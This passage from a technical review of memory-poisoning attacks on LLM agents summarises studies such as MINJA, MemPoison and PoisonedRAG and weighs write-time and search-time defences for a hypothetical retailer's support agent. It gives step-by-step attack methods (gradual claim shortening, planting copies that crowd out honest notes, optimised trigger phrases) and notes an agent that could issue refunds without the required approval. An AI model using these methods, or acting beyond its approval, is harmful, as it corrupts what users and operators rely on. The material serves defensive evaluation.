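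The researchers also mention a compaction threshold of 2,200 characters in HERMES. In Nous Research's documentation, 2,200 characters is a limit on the size of the agent's notes, and a write that would exceed it returns an error instead of starting automatic compaction. The two accounts may describe different versions.

The study has limits that affect how a reviewer can use these numbers. It tested one model, and Pulipaka and colleagues found that models differ greatly in how often they store hostile content. For email, Slack and web browsing, the benchmark placed the payload beside the user's request instead of sending it through a real tool. The payload came with a label and an instruction to treat it as untrusted, which could have made the agents more careful than they would be in practice. But the follow-up question always concerned the same subject as the planted entry, which made later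 influence more likely than in everyday use.

### An ordinary user with a shared store

MPBench has no results for an ordinary user who poisons a shared store. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies this attacker with an attack called MINJA. The agents in the study save past questions together with the reasoning that answered them. For each new question, the system retrieves similar past ones as worked examples, which the model tends to imitate.

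Suppose the attacker wants questions about patient A to return the records of patient B. The attack then works as follows:

1. The attacker asks an ordinary question about A and adds a claim that A's records have moved to B.
2. The agent accepts the claim. Its reasoning begins with a step that links A to B, and the system saves the question and the reasoning as an entry.
3. The attacker asks more questions of this kind and shortens the added claim each time. The search returns the earlier poisoned entries as examples, so the agent keeps producing the false step.
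4. Eventually the question contains no false claim at all, but the agent's saved reasoning still does.
5. A doctor asks about A. The search returns the planted entries because the questions are alike, and the agent looks up B.

The gradual shortening helps the attacker because an entry with a long, odd claim in its question would match a normal question poorly. The shortening also leaves little for a reviewer to notice, since the final question is ordinary and the agent wrote the false reasoning itself.

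Dong and colleagues tested an agent for medical records, one for online shopping and one for multiple-choice questions, using GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each combination of agent, model and dataset, they tried nine victim-target pairs. The attacker sent 10 or 15 questions per pair, mixed with 30 or 50 harmless questions from other users.

The write success rate averaged 98.2%, and 76.8% of later test questions produced the attacker's reasoning. The write success rate stayed above 95% in all six combinations, consistent with Schneider's summary, but the share of questions that produced the attacker's reasoning exceeded 70% in only three. That share ranged from 57.0% for GPT-4 on the medical dataset MIMIC-III to 98.9% for GPT-4o in the shop. It covers all the test questions, including any for which the search returned no planted entry, so it can't be compared directly with MPBench's figures for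 later influence.

*When Agents Remember Too Much* calls this kind of attacker impractical because he would need the user's credentials. This objection is fair for a personal assistant with a private store, but employees who share a store already have their own accounts.

User approval is also a weak control in this case, because during the attack the user is the attacker. The shopping agent saved only tasks that the user judged it had carried out correctly.

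### The attack on a store that already has entries

The harmless questions in MINJA's main experiments were unrelated to the victim. In real use, a store would probably contain correct entries about the same patient, which would compete with the planted ones. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (January 2026) tested this situation on a medical-records agent with GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

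The researchers first attacked an empty store. They then repeated the attack on a store with six legitimate entries, four about general health questions and two about the victim. In further runs, they increased the number of attack questions from two to four and varied how many entries the search returned.

| Store before the attack | Attack questions | Entries returned | Attack success, GPT-4o-mini | Attack success, Llama-3.1-8B |
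|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six legitimate entries | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six legitimate entries | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six legitimate entries | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

Six legitimate entries were enough to stop most of the attacks. With GPT-4o-mini, the planted entries reached the context less often because the legitimate ones matched the question better. The paper reports this as a fall in injection success from 100% to 26.67%, although its explanation is about retrieval rather than injection. For Llama, injection success stayed near 100%, and the paper suggests that the model followed the correct examples instead. Returning more entries partly restored the attacker's advantage, because lower-ranked entries then reached the model too.

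The experiment used only one pair of patients and one test question. Its search compared texts by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one text into another. The planted entries contained a second patient number and extra words, which worsen their score on this measure. A search by meaning could rank them differently, so the drop may be a different size in semantic memory search.

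In a hospital with millions of records, most would not compete for the same question, so the researchers go too far in expecting the attack to be very difficult there. When Dong and colleagues raised the number of harmless questions from 25 to 100, the attack's effectiveness fell from 68.9% to 31.1% on MIMIC-III, but it was still 88.9% on a second medical dataset and 97.8% in the shop.

More recent evidence also suggests that a full store weakens such attacks without preventing them. In one part of MemoryDojo, Yang and colleagues filled each system with about 50 sessions of harmless conversation before the attack. All five systems then retrieved planted content less often, but it still changed later behaviour in four of them. This happened at least once in 45.16% of runs with Memora and never with Letta. The legitimate entries gave almost no protection on the write path, as four of the systems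 still stored the hostile text in more than 95% of runs.

### The support agent's write paths

At the furniture retailer, the shopper's statement about refunds is a case of fact injection through a standing policy. It doesn't tell the agent to save anything, so the company could block every ticket that asks the agent to remember something and still store this one. Such a block would also lose useful notes, such as a customer's request to remember that parcels should go to a neighbour.

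In a long dispute, the shopper could also repeat the claim in each of twenty messages, and it may then appear in the summary as an agreed condition. The same could happen later when the nightly job merges old notes, especially if it discards the ticket numbers.

Saved procedures could cause problems even without an attacker. Suppose an employee approves a £900 refund by telephone and the agent completes it. If the agent saves the steps it saw as a successful routine, the saved procedure will leave out the approval. The agent might then issue refunds to other customers without approval, and each refund that goes through would seem to confirm the routine.

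The temporary worker can try MINJA if the service saves employees' questions and the agent's reasoning as examples. All three organisations share a memory store, so his entries could also reach staff at the shoe shop. He would have the best chance with a new customer, because there would be few correct notes for the search to return instead of his.

### Questions for any write path

1. **Which events can cause a write?** The answer should include background reviews, the end of a session and jobs that merge entries, as well as calls to the memory tool.
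2. **Who chooses the wording?** If a model rewrites the text, the reviewer needs to see whether the original and its source remain available.
3. **Which sources are in the context at that moment?** A write that follows a user's request may still draw on a web page the agent opened earlier.
4. **What may each source contribute?** A ticket can reasonably supply a delivery preference. It shouldn't be able to create a payment rule or change a colleague's address.
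5. **What does the check before saving compare?** If it reads each new entry alone, an attacker can spread a false claim over several.
6. **Could the person who approves an entry be the attacker?** In a shared store, approval by the user who caused the write protects nobody else.
7. **Can the agent save planted content again?** In MemoryDojo's runs with untuned attack text, 18% to 40% of the later sessions that retrieved hostile content retrieved a copy written after the original. This happened even though the benchmark left retrieved memories out of new write records.
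8. **Does the service keep another copy?** HERMES stores all past conversations in a searchable database besides its short notes, so a check on the notes alone may leave the same text within the agent's reach.
9. **What happens when the store is full?** HERMES has to shorten or remove old notes before it can add a new one. The reviewer should test whether a flood of outside text can push out correct entries.

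## Judging the controls on what is stored

The shopper's statement about refunds reached the memory store because no check stopped it between the ticket and the database. A company can add several kinds of control there, some of which check a candidate entry's wording and others its source. The refund statement has ordinary wording but a suspicious source, so whether the company catches it depends largely on which kind of control it uses.

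### Narrow write rules

A narrow write rule lists what an agent may store. Dash and colleagues consider it the simplest first defence because OpenClaw, which has a more conservative policy, stored far fewer attacks than HERMES. But OpenClaw's advantage shrank to eight percentage points with conditional commands, which suggests that an agent that rarely saves anything on its own may still save what a text tells it to.

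A rule in the system prompt also lets the model decide what to store. Software can enforce a stricter version by giving each source a fixed set of fields. A ticket to the furniture retailer could then supply a delivery preference or a contact time, but not a refund approval. The service would lose notes that fit no field, such as one saying that a customer's doorbell is broken. A false value in a permitted field would still be stored, such as a stranger's address as the new delivery address.

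### User confirmation

With user confirmation, the system shows the user a proposed entry and treats it as trusted only after the user accepts it. *PerMIT*, published in October 2026, describes a strict version in which stored text never changes and untrusted text keeps its label. When the user accepts an entry, the system copies exactly the text on the screen into a new, trusted entry and leaves the untrusted original in place. No other operation can make untrusted text trusted. The exact copy matters because a user who saw only a summary could approve instructions that the summary left out.

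In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, an ordinary "yes" in the conversation triggered the memory write. Confirmation should therefore require a separate button, shown next to the full entry and its source. The person confirming also has to know whether the entry is true, and an employee who approves hundreds of notes a day will probably stop checking them against the customer's records.

### Text filters

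A text filter reads incoming content or a candidate entry and blocks whatever looks like an attack. In June 2026, Dash and colleagues ran four prompt injection detectors on attacks from MPBench and used 2,997 harmless examples to measure false alarms. They then retrained or adapted three of the detectors for memory poisoning.

| Detector | All attacks caught | Harmless cases flagged | Strong-signal attacks caught | Weak-signal attacks caught |
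|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard | 38.33% | 0.33% | 51.67% | 18.34% |
| DataFilter | 23.00% | 53.33% | 28.86% | 10.74% |
| CommandSans | 52.33% | 45.00% | 68.33% | 28.34% |
| PromptArmor | 67.67% | 1.00% | 84.44% | 42.50% |
| PIGuard, retrained | 47.67% | 5.33% | 48.33% | 46.66% |
| CommandSans, retrained | 61.00% | 8.67% | 72.78% | 43.33% |
| PromptArmor, adapted | 61.60% | 2.67% | 74.45% | 42.34% |

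PromptArmor, which uses a 70-billion-parameter LLM as its judge, has the best balance. It catches 84.44% of attacks that contain visible commands or similar signals, but only 42.50% of those that look like ordinary facts or records. Its overall rate of 67.67% implies that about 60% of the attacks were of the first kind, so the rate would be lower against an attacker who avoids such signals.

Retraining helped little overall. PromptArmor got worse on both measures. PIGuard caught more than twice as many weak-signal attacks, but its false alarms rose sixteenfold. CommandSans improved the most, mainly because it flagged far fewer harmless cases, but it still flagged almost 9% of them.

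A false alarm rate of 1% sounds low, but nearly all writes in a working service are harmless. Suppose the support agent makes 100,000 memory writes, of which 100 are malicious. With PromptArmor's original rates:

- It catches 100 × 67.67%, or about 68 malicious writes.
- It misses the other 32.
- It raises 99,900 × 1.00%, or 999 false alarms.

Only 68 of the 1,067 alarms, about 6%, concern a real attack. At one minute per alarm, an employee would need almost 18 hours to read them all, and would still not see the 32 malicious writes that raised no alarm. If the attackers used only fact-like payloads, PromptArmor would catch about 43 malicious writes, miss about 57, and raise the same 999 false alarms.

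The figure of 100 malicious writes is an assumption. A reviewer can put a service's own numbers into the general formula, where b is the malicious share of all writes, TPR is the share of attacks caught and FPR is the share of harmless writes flagged:

share of alarms that are real = (b × TPR) / (b × TPR + (1 − b) × FPR)

If the filter blocks content automatically, false alarms also reduce what the agent can do. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) cites an earlier test without attacks in which a detector's false alarms cut GPT-4o's success on ordinary tasks from 69.0% to 41.5%.

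Two other studies also found that controls often miss attacks in ordinary wording. One of them, *When Agents Remember Too Much* (July 2026), reported that PromptArmor, running on GPT-5.4-mini, caught 85% of emails with authoritative instructions but only 6% of those with false facts or polite requests. DataFilter caught neither kind.

In *Utility Under Attack*, Karunanidhi (2026) tested the author's own memory system, Aegis, with plain false statements. One planted entry gave the user's number of playlists as 15 instead of 20. Aegis's filter had caught 83.2% of indirect prompt injections in a separate test, but it let through all 360 false entries. Those entries made up 1.2% of the store and cut the accuracy of later answers from 85% to 30%. The attacker knew which questions to expect, so the drop could be smaller in normal use. The filter's failure depends less on that knowledge, because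 nothing in a sentence about 15 playlists reveals that the true number is 20.

### Prompt hardening and marked text

Prompt hardening adds rules to the system prompt, such as one against forming memories from instructions in outside content. Marking, also called spotlighting, puts tags around outside text and tells the model not to save anything inside them. Both try to influence the model's decision about what to save but leave the write path unchanged.

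Pulipaka and colleagues tested these defences in May 2026 on models that call a memory-writing tool. The researchers wrote the rules for plain hardening themselves. For optimised hardening, a program called GEPA repeatedly revised the rules against evasive attacks. The researchers also ran an adaptive attack, repeating the search for an effective payload with access to the defended prompt format.

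The table gives write success rates in per cent for 500 cases about preferences, beliefs and other conversational behaviour. Each pair lists the rate for the base attack first, then the adaptive one. The column without a defence covers only the base attack.

| Model | No defence | Plain hardening | Optimised hardening | Marking | Plain hardening and marking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 99.4 | 96.8 / 93.2 | 0.0 / 2.6 | 69.6 / 84.0 | 16.0 / 26.4 |
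| GPT-5.5 | 99.8 | 94.6 / 90.4 | 1.2 / 15.2 | 4.6 / 4.8 | 1.8 / 2.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 64.2 | 21.0 / 6.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.6 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 0.0 / 0.2 |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 95.0 | 86.6 / 98.8 | 6.2 / 64.6 | 4.8 / 3.2 | 3.4 / 3.0 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 96.2 | 89.4 / 96.6 | 0.4 / 25.2 | 78.8 / 67.4 | 68.2 / 56.4 |

Optimised hardening holds the write success rate on Kimi-K2.6 to 6.2%, but the rate rises to 64.6% when the attacker adapts. On DeepSeek it rises from 0.4% to 25.2%, although the paper's text gives the second figure as 21.8%. On Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the rate stays at or near zero with every defence except plain hardening, under which the base attack succeeds against Claude 21.0% of the time.

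The best control depends on the model. Against the adaptive attack, marking works much better than optimised hardening on Kimi, and the reverse is true on DeepSeek. A company that replaces its model therefore has to repeat the test. The adaptive attack sometimes did worse than the base attack, so the search did not always find the best payload. A reviewer should use the higher of the base and adaptive results and still treat it as a minimum.

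The researchers found that plain and optimised hardening did not make the model worse at saving something when asked directly. They did not report the same check for marking. How much useful information marking would keep out of memory depends on the product. The support agent, for example, learns most of its useful facts from tickets, and a model that obeyed the marks would save none of them. The results also don't cover systems in which a separate memory manager writes to memory, because that manager needs its own rules.

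Pulipaka and colleagues also tried a scanner that removes hostile passages before the assistant reads a document. The best version, using Gemma-4-26B, scored above 0.96 for locating them. But these passages were instructions to save a memory, so the result is little evidence that the scanner would catch plain false facts.

### Provenance labels

A provenance label records the channel through which an entry arrived, which the software can identify without interpreting the text. Aegis, for instance, labels user messages as trusted and web pages, tool outputs and other agents' messages as untrusted. A component can lower the trust level of what it writes but can't raise it above the component's own level. Karunanidhi stresses that the label doesn't indicate whether an entry is true.

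The record's usefulness depends on which fields it includes. *SuperLocalMemory* (2026), a memory system for several agents, stores four with each entry: the agent that created it, the interface it came through, that agent's trust score at the time, and a history of changes. An administrator can use them to isolate everything a suspect agent wrote. They would be too coarse for the support agent, because the same agent writes every note. The furniture retailer would also need to store the ticket number and the sender.

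Labels fail when the system loses track of where a text came from. Karunanidhi summarizes an argument by Louck that attackers can launder a text's origin in at least three ways: the agent may restate the text in a summary, a trusted tool may repeat it, or the attacker may invent a second source to corroborate it. According to Louck's proof, no defence that relies only on the text's content or on how it was derived is secure against this, so the system has to attach the origin when it stores the text, in a form that later steps can't alter.

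If the record of where a text came from is lost, searching for copied phrases will not restore it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, cites work on a system called NeuroTaint, which emphasizes that hostile influence can survive rewording and reuse in memory. The software therefore has to pass the origin label on to any new text the agent derives from the original. If the agent writes a summary from one employee message and one ticket, the summary should get the lower of the two trust levels.

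Under this rule, a single web page makes an entire long session untrusted, so strict use of the labels can remove good information. In Karunanidhi's tests, a ranking penalty strong enough to resist the attack also excluded correct entries, and accuracy fell to about 4% when the answers came from untrusted sources. A better use of the label is to limit what the agent may do with an entry. For example, the agent could use a note from a ticket to word a reply but not to authorise a refund.

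### Trust scores

A trust score condenses several signals into one number, and the system saves an entry only if the number is high enough. The danger is that an attacker can influence some of the signals. *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) found that scores inferred from content reward text that sounds confident. It proposes to cap the score by source:

trust = min(provenance score, content score)

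If a ticket has a provenance score of 0.2 and a text score of 0.95, the result is the lower score, 0.2. Averaging the two would give 0.575, and better wording could raise that average further.

*Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* shows that a trust score without such a cap can be badly wrong. In January 2026 the researchers sent 101 malicious queries to a medical-records agent. A first check inspected the input and the output. A second check combined signals such as the safety of the generated code, its relevance to the question and the presence of known poisoning phrases into a trust score between 0 and 1.

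With GPT-4o-mini as both agent and guard, the second check rejected all 23 entries that reached it. This kept malicious entries out but left the store empty, so the agent could learn nothing. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, the check accepted 82 of 151 entries, 54 of them malicious. It gave all 82 a perfect score of 1.0, so a later filter with a threshold of 0.5 would have kept them all. The check accepted the malicious entries even though its score used the correct answers from the test dataset, which a live service would not have.

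AM-Sentry, the defence that *When Agents Remember Too Much* proposes, has three write policies. The lightest asks an LLM only whether an entry will be useful. In the middle policy, an LLM gives four scores between 0 and 1, and ordinary code combines them:

usefulness = 0.6 × future use + 0.4 × reliability

vulnerability = type × (1 − origin)

The code stores an entry if its usefulness is above 0.4 and its vulnerability is below 0.6. The type score is 1.0 for an instruction, 0.7 for a workflow, 0.1 for contact information and 0 for a fact. The origin score is 1.0 for the user's own statement and 0.2 for an untrusted email. An instruction in an untrusted email has a vulnerability of 1.0 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, which is above the 0.6 limit, so the code rejects it.

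However, the formula has a gap. If the LLM classifies the refund statement as a fact, its vulnerability is 0 × 0.8 = 0, whatever the source. Even if classified as a workflow, it would score only 0.56. A false change of a colleague's email address, the paper's own example of the attack, scores 0.08. These entries need only a good usefulness score to be stored.

Under the strictest policy, an LLM checks each entry against a list of seven items. The entry is rejected immediately if the LLM judges that it could change the agent's behaviour in a harmful way. Otherwise, the policy calculates a weighted score from the other six items. A second LLM then looks for signs that the entry has manipulated the first one.

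In July 2026, the researchers tested the policies on five agents, using false facts and polite requests as attacks. The middle policy still admitted between 70% and 84% of the attacks with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The strictest admitted 15% on average with GPT-5.4-mini, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Gemini-2.5-Flash, but 77% with Llama 3.1 8B, which had difficulty applying the checklist. Adding a second check at search time reduced the share of attacks that changed the agent's behaviour to below 12% on average with the other three models and to 20% with Llama.

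The defence reduced usefulness only slightly in a simulated working week. For the agent A-Mem, turning on the strictest policy or the search-time check lowered the overlap between its answers and the reference answers by 0.01 to 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1 with most models. The overlap fell more with Llama because it also blocked many legitimate entries. The researchers chose the weights by intuition and tested only attackers who did not know about the defence. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, adapting the attack raised the write success rate on Kimi-K2.6 under optimised hardening about tenfold, so the 15% is probably optimistic.

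### Entries that are harmful only together or later

Most of these controls check each entry on its own when it is written, so they can miss a false claim that an attacker has split over several entries. They can also miss an entry that has no effect until a certain task triggers it, such as a note that adds an outside recipient only to the month-end financial report.

*MemPoison* measured both cases in July 2026 with 1,227 test cases and ten models, including GPT-5 and Gemini-3 Flash. The table shows some of the defences. Its last three columns give the share of cases in which the agent did what the attacker wanted.

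| Defence | Ordinary tasks correct | Single entry | Combined entries | Entry with a trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.40% | 45.37% | 51.73% | 76.72% |
| Consistency check before saving | 93.71% | 4.77% | 22.54% | 27.80% |
| LLM judge before saving | 93.81% | 12.11% | 22.42% | 19.23% |
| Input moderation | 93.60% | 14.74% | 31.63% | 39.63% |
| Memory sanitization | 92.98% | 8.36% | 29.80% | 36.99% |
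| Perplexity filter | 61.28% | 50.49% | 45.18% | 68.75% |
| Several defences together | 93.77% | 3.94% | 11.64% | 14.16% |

The consistency check removed 89% of the successful single-entry attacks, but only 56% of the combined ones and 64% of those with a trigger. The researchers call both of the harder types structural blind spots. This overstates the problem for triggers, since the LLM judge reduced those attacks by 75%, slightly more than it reduced single-entry attacks. The judge can read a trigger condition in an entry and assess what would happen when it applies, but when a claim is split across entries, part of it is missing from the judge's input.

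Input moderation and memory sanitization, the two defences from the medical-records study, reduced attacks considerably here without emptying the store. This suggests that their results depend heavily on the implementation and the model. The perplexity filter, which blocks text to which a language model assigns low probability, stopped few attacks and caused a third of the ordinary tasks to fail.

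To check the explanation for combined attacks, the researchers removed entries from the search results and asked the model again. Let Δ₁ be the change in the answer without the first entry, Δ₂ the change without the second, and Δ₁₂ the change without both. The interaction between the entries is

Ω = Δ₁ + Δ₂ − Δ₁₂

A full change from the attacker's answer to the correct one counts as 1. If the attack needs both entries, removing either one or both produces that change, so Ω = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. If the entries contribute independently, Ω is 0. The measured average for combined attacks was 0.176, which supports the explanation but also shows that many entries had some effect alone.

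Combined attacks can fail because a search has to return all the parts together. With write-time defences on, the search failed to do this in 38.59% of cases. When it did return all the parts, 83.6% of the attacks still worked.

*MemIncept*, an attack presented at the ICML conference in 2026, addresses this weakness. It optimises a set of harmless-looking queries in two passes. One makes the queries jointly lead to the attacker's goal, and the other keeps them close in meaning to questions that victims are likely to ask. The researchers report that the attack succeeds about as often as openly malicious ones, and that filters and human inspectors had difficulty flagging the queries. Users asked for confirmation would therefore probably miss them too.

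A better check compares each new entry with related entries already in the store, especially those from the same source. This requires an extra search and a longer model call for every write. An attacker who splits an attack across several entries can still make them look unrelated by using several accounts.

### Quarantine and its cost on ordinary traffic

A quarantined entry stays in the database, but normal searches leave it out until someone releases or deletes it. This suits uncertain cases better than rejection, because the service can recover a useful note. Dash and colleagues suggest using provenance to decide which entries to isolate. They also suggest checking stored entries against what the agent may store, what it may do and which addresses it may contact. Quarantine fails if another process ignores it, for example if the support agent's nightly job merges a quarantined note into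 a normal one.

Bhowmik measured the effects of such decisions when there is no attack. The test, published in September 2026, used five long conversations, the memory system Mem0 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. An LLM that screened each message before it was saved blocked 9 of 2,250, the same three messages in each of three runs, and increased the number of tokens by 1.5%. At that rate, 99,900 harmless writes would produce about 400 false alarms, but this estimate is based on only three distinct messages.

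The screening caused no detectable loss of accuracy, but the test was too small to rule out a loss of a few points. Accuracy can also stay the same when entries are wrongly removed. A similar check at search time withheld at least one entry on 14.9% of questions without a measurable effect on the answers, and an audit found no good reason for 48 of 50 sampled removals. A provenance check appeared to do no harm, but only because every message in the data counted as the user's own, so it had nothing to block.

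### Choosing controls for the support agent

The controls would treat the refund statement very differently.

| Control | Likely effect on the refund statement | Cost to the furniture retailer |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fields for tickets | The software has nowhere to save it | Useful notes that fit no field |
| Confirmation by an employee | An attentive employee rejects it | Time spent on every note |
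| Text filter | It probably passes as an ordinary statement | Time spent on false alarms |
| Prompt hardening | It depends on the model and the exact rules | New tests after every change of model |
| Marking tickets as untrusted | A compliant model saves nothing from the ticket | The useful notes in tickets as well |
| Provenance label | It enters the store with the shopper as its source | Changes to every step that copies or merges text |
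| Trust score capped by source | It scores low however well the shopper words it | Some true statements from customers |
| Quarantine | It waits for review if the rules cover claims about payments | Delays and a queue that someone has to work through |

The company should start with fixed fields and provenance labels, because ordinary software enforces both without relying on a model to recognise an attack. The company can quarantine claims about payments or permissions that arrive in a ticket, which keeps the queue short enough for people to read. A text filter is a reasonable addition against visible commands, but the company shouldn't rely on it to stop false facts.

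Even this combination would let a false delivery address into the store, because a ticket can be a legitimate source of delivery addresses. The false entry can do harm only if a later search returns it.

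## Whether planted content can be made to rank highly

Suppose a stranger writes to the furniture retailer in a customer's name and gives a new delivery address, and the agent saves it. The only correct record is an employee's two-year-old note that this customer's parcels go to her workshop. When the customer needs a replacement wardrobe door, the agent searches its memory for where to send it. Cosine similarity measures only relevance, so the false address can match the search as well as the true one, or better if the stranger words it carefully.

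### Wording an entry for the search

Pulipaka and colleagues describe the attacker's task as an optimization problem. Let m be the planted entry, C(m) the set of rewordings that keep its meaning, Q the questions the attacker expects, e the embedding model and sim the cosine similarity. The attacker looks for the rewording m′ in C(m) with the highest average score:

(1 / |Q|) × Σ sim(e(m′), e(q)), summed over every q in Q

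In their procedure, an LLM proposes rewordings and a program scores them against the expected questions. A second LLM rejects any that change the meaning. The attacker keeps the highest-scoring rewording that remains, or the original text if none remain. Besides the LLMs, the attacker needs only a plausible list of questions and an embedding model.

Under this formula, if all embeddings have length 1, the entry with the highest average score points in the direction of the average query. For queries at (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), the average is (0.8, 0.4), and an entry in that direction scores 0.89 with both. The more the expected queries differ, the lower this score is. An attacker who wants to cover many subjects therefore needs several entries or has to accept a lower rank.

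### How copies crowd out an honest entry

Suppose the agent's query is the vector (1, 0) and the search returns the three highest-scoring entries. The employee's note at (0.8, 0.6) scores 0.80, and two less relevant notes score 0.60 and 0. The stranger's entry at (0.96, 0.28) scores 0.96, and near-copies of it score about the same.

| Planted copies | Scores of the top three | Employee's note |
|---|---|---|
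| 0 | 0.80, 0.60, 0 | First |
| 1 | 0.96, 0.80, 0.60 | Second |
| 2 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.80 | Third |
| 3 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 | Missing |

If only one copy is planted, the model receives two addresses and may detect the conflict. Three copies fill all the search results, so the model receives only the false address. Returning four entries would bring the employee's note back, but the stranger could displace it again by sending another ticket.

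The number of planted entries can matter even when the honest entry is still among the results. According to *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025), PoisonedRAG, an early attack on document search, works only when planted texts outnumber those with the correct answer.

### Attacks on questions and topics

Some attacks target a particular question or a whole topic, so that ordinary queries about it retrieve the planted entry. Others work only when the query contains a specific trigger phrase.

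*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) tested planted texts aimed at chosen questions. Each text has to rank in the top-k for its question and, when it is the only context, lead the model to the attacker's answer. These aims can conflict, since a copy of the question would rank very high but answer nothing. The researchers therefore built each text from two parts, one for the search and one for the model. Their attacker could add texts but couldn't read the collection or query the model, and in the harder version also knew nothing about the search. Five planted texts per question, among 2,681,468 clean ones, produced the attacker's answer 97% of the time on one dataset. The study covered eight language models of the time, including GPT-4 and LLaMA-2. The size of the collection gave little protection because a planted text has to outrank only the few texts close to the same question.

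Srivastava and He (2025), in *MemoryGraft*, planted records of supposedly successful past tasks in an agent's memory. They tested MetaGPT's DataInterpreter, a data-analysis agent, with GPT-4o in December 2025. The attacker supplies a document, such as a README file, containing code that the agent runs. The code builds a store of 100 harmless records and 10 planted ones that recommend unsafe shortcuts, such as skipping validation. Over 12 ordinary questions, the search returned 48 records, and 23 of them (47.9%) were planted, about five times their share of the store.

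This agent combines the top three results from a keyword search with the top three from an embedding search, so a planted record has to rank in the top three of only one. Srivastava and He consider this a key reason for their result, but they give no figures for either search alone. The 47.9% is also a poor estimate for other services, because the attacker's own file supplied the honest records that the planted ones had to beat, and the researchers wrote all 12 questions. They conclude that the agent adopted the shortcuts, but they measured only retrieval.

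In *ER-MIA* (February 2026), Piehl, Xi and colleagues tested two memory systems, Mem0 and A-Mem, on questions about long conversations. Their attacker has access only to the chat. In one attack, the attacker has seen past conversations but doesn't know the later questions, and plants close variants of stored facts. A variant may contradict the fact, tell the model to deny it or just scramble its words. In the other attack, the attacker knows the question and plants one or two entries that repeat it with an invented answer.

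With Mem0 and Llama 3.2 3B, a search for ten entries returned at least one planted entry for 99.8% of questions under the contradiction attack and 98.6% under the question-targeted attack. These rates are less surprising given that the attacker had prepared an entry for each targeted question. Answers were scored by F1, which measures word overlap with the correct answer, here on a scale from 0 to 100. Raising k, the number of entries returned, from 10 to 30 increased F1 from 23.6 to 25.6 when there was no attack, but lowered it from 11.3 to 10.4 under the contradiction attack. A larger k therefore does not reliably solve the problem of planted entries crowding out genuine ones.

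Even entries with scrambled words cut Mem0's average F1 by 38% and A-Mem's by 6%. These entries contain no usable claim, so much of the harm may come from the places they take up in the search results. But Mem0 also lets an LLM update or delete old entries when similar ones arrive, so some legitimate facts may have disappeared before the search. When the attacker knew the question, one planted entry per question cut A-Mem's score by 40%, nearly as much as the 44% drop for Mem0.

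### Attacks that wait for a phrase

AgentPoison (Chen et al., 2024) optimizes a trigger so that any query containing it has an embedding close to those of the planted entries. *SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) reports a 62.6% success rate for the attack, measured from query to final action. The attacker needed direct write access to the database.

*MemPoison*, a May 2026 paper by Wang, Yang and colleagues that shares its name with the benchmark described earlier, removes that requirement. The attacker chats with an agent whose memory other people share, or places text on a page that the agent will read. The attacker prepares the trigger beforehand with a public embedding model. The design has three parts:

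- An LLM writes a sentence that ties the trigger to the false content, so that the memory system saves both as one fact.
- The trigger resembles the name of a person, place or organization, because models usually leave names alone when they rewrite text.
- A search over possible trigger words pulls all texts with the trigger together in the embedding space and pushes them away from ordinary texts.

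The third part minimizes two quantities. For sample texts x₁ to x_B that contain the trigger, with average embedding μ, they are

concentration = average of ‖e(xᵢ) − μ‖²

isolation = average of max(0, d − ‖e(xᵢ) − cₙ‖)

where the cₙ are the centres of clusters of ordinary texts and d is a chosen safety distance. A low concentration value means that a query with the trigger will land near the planted entry. The isolation value reaches zero when every triggered text is at least d away from every ordinary cluster, which keeps the entry out of normal searches.

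The table shows results for a personal assistant with 2,000 legitimate entries and one planted entry. "Ranked first" and "Succeeded" are shares of the test queries that contained the trigger. They seem to include cases where the write had already failed, so a reviewer shouldn't multiply the columns.

| Memory system | Written | Ranked first | Succeeded | AgentPoison succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
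| Plain store, no rewriting | 100% | 100% | 99% | 72% |
| A-Mem | 100% | 93% | 89% | 31% |
| LangMem | 91% | 90% | 83% | 2% |
| Mem0 | 98% | 98% | 95% | 2% |

The planted entry still ranked first among 7,000 honest ones in more than 95% of cases. The trigger also worked on many embedding models besides the one the attacker used to prepare it. Of the eight embedding models that Wang and colleagues compared, those that give fairly high similarity scores even to unrelated texts tended to be easier targets. A reviewer can check whether a service's model does this by scoring a few thousand random pairs of entries from the service's own store.

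The researchers also attacked HERMES, with success rates from 12% on Claude Opus 4.6 to 100% on three of the seven models tested. Because HERMES loads its notes without a search, these figures reflect what the agent saves more than how content ranks.

A trigger works only if it appears in a search query. An ordinary customer of the furniture retailer would never type an invented company name, but the attacker can put it in a second ticket. If the agent uses the ticket's text as its search query, the attacker controls both the planted entry and the query. A reviewer who tries only ordinary questions will not find such an entry.

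### Controls on the search results

Most controls at this stage reorder the results or remove some of them. Each can also remove the employee's legitimate note, because it is old, exists only once, and doesn't closely match the wording of the question.

**A minimum score** stops the search from filling spare result slots with irrelevant notes. It does little against an attacker who has optimized planted text to score highly. A threshold of 0.90 would keep every planted copy, at 0.96, and drop the employee's note, at 0.80. The threshold also has to suit the embedding model, since a score of 0.80 is weak evidence of relevance if unrelated texts often reach it.

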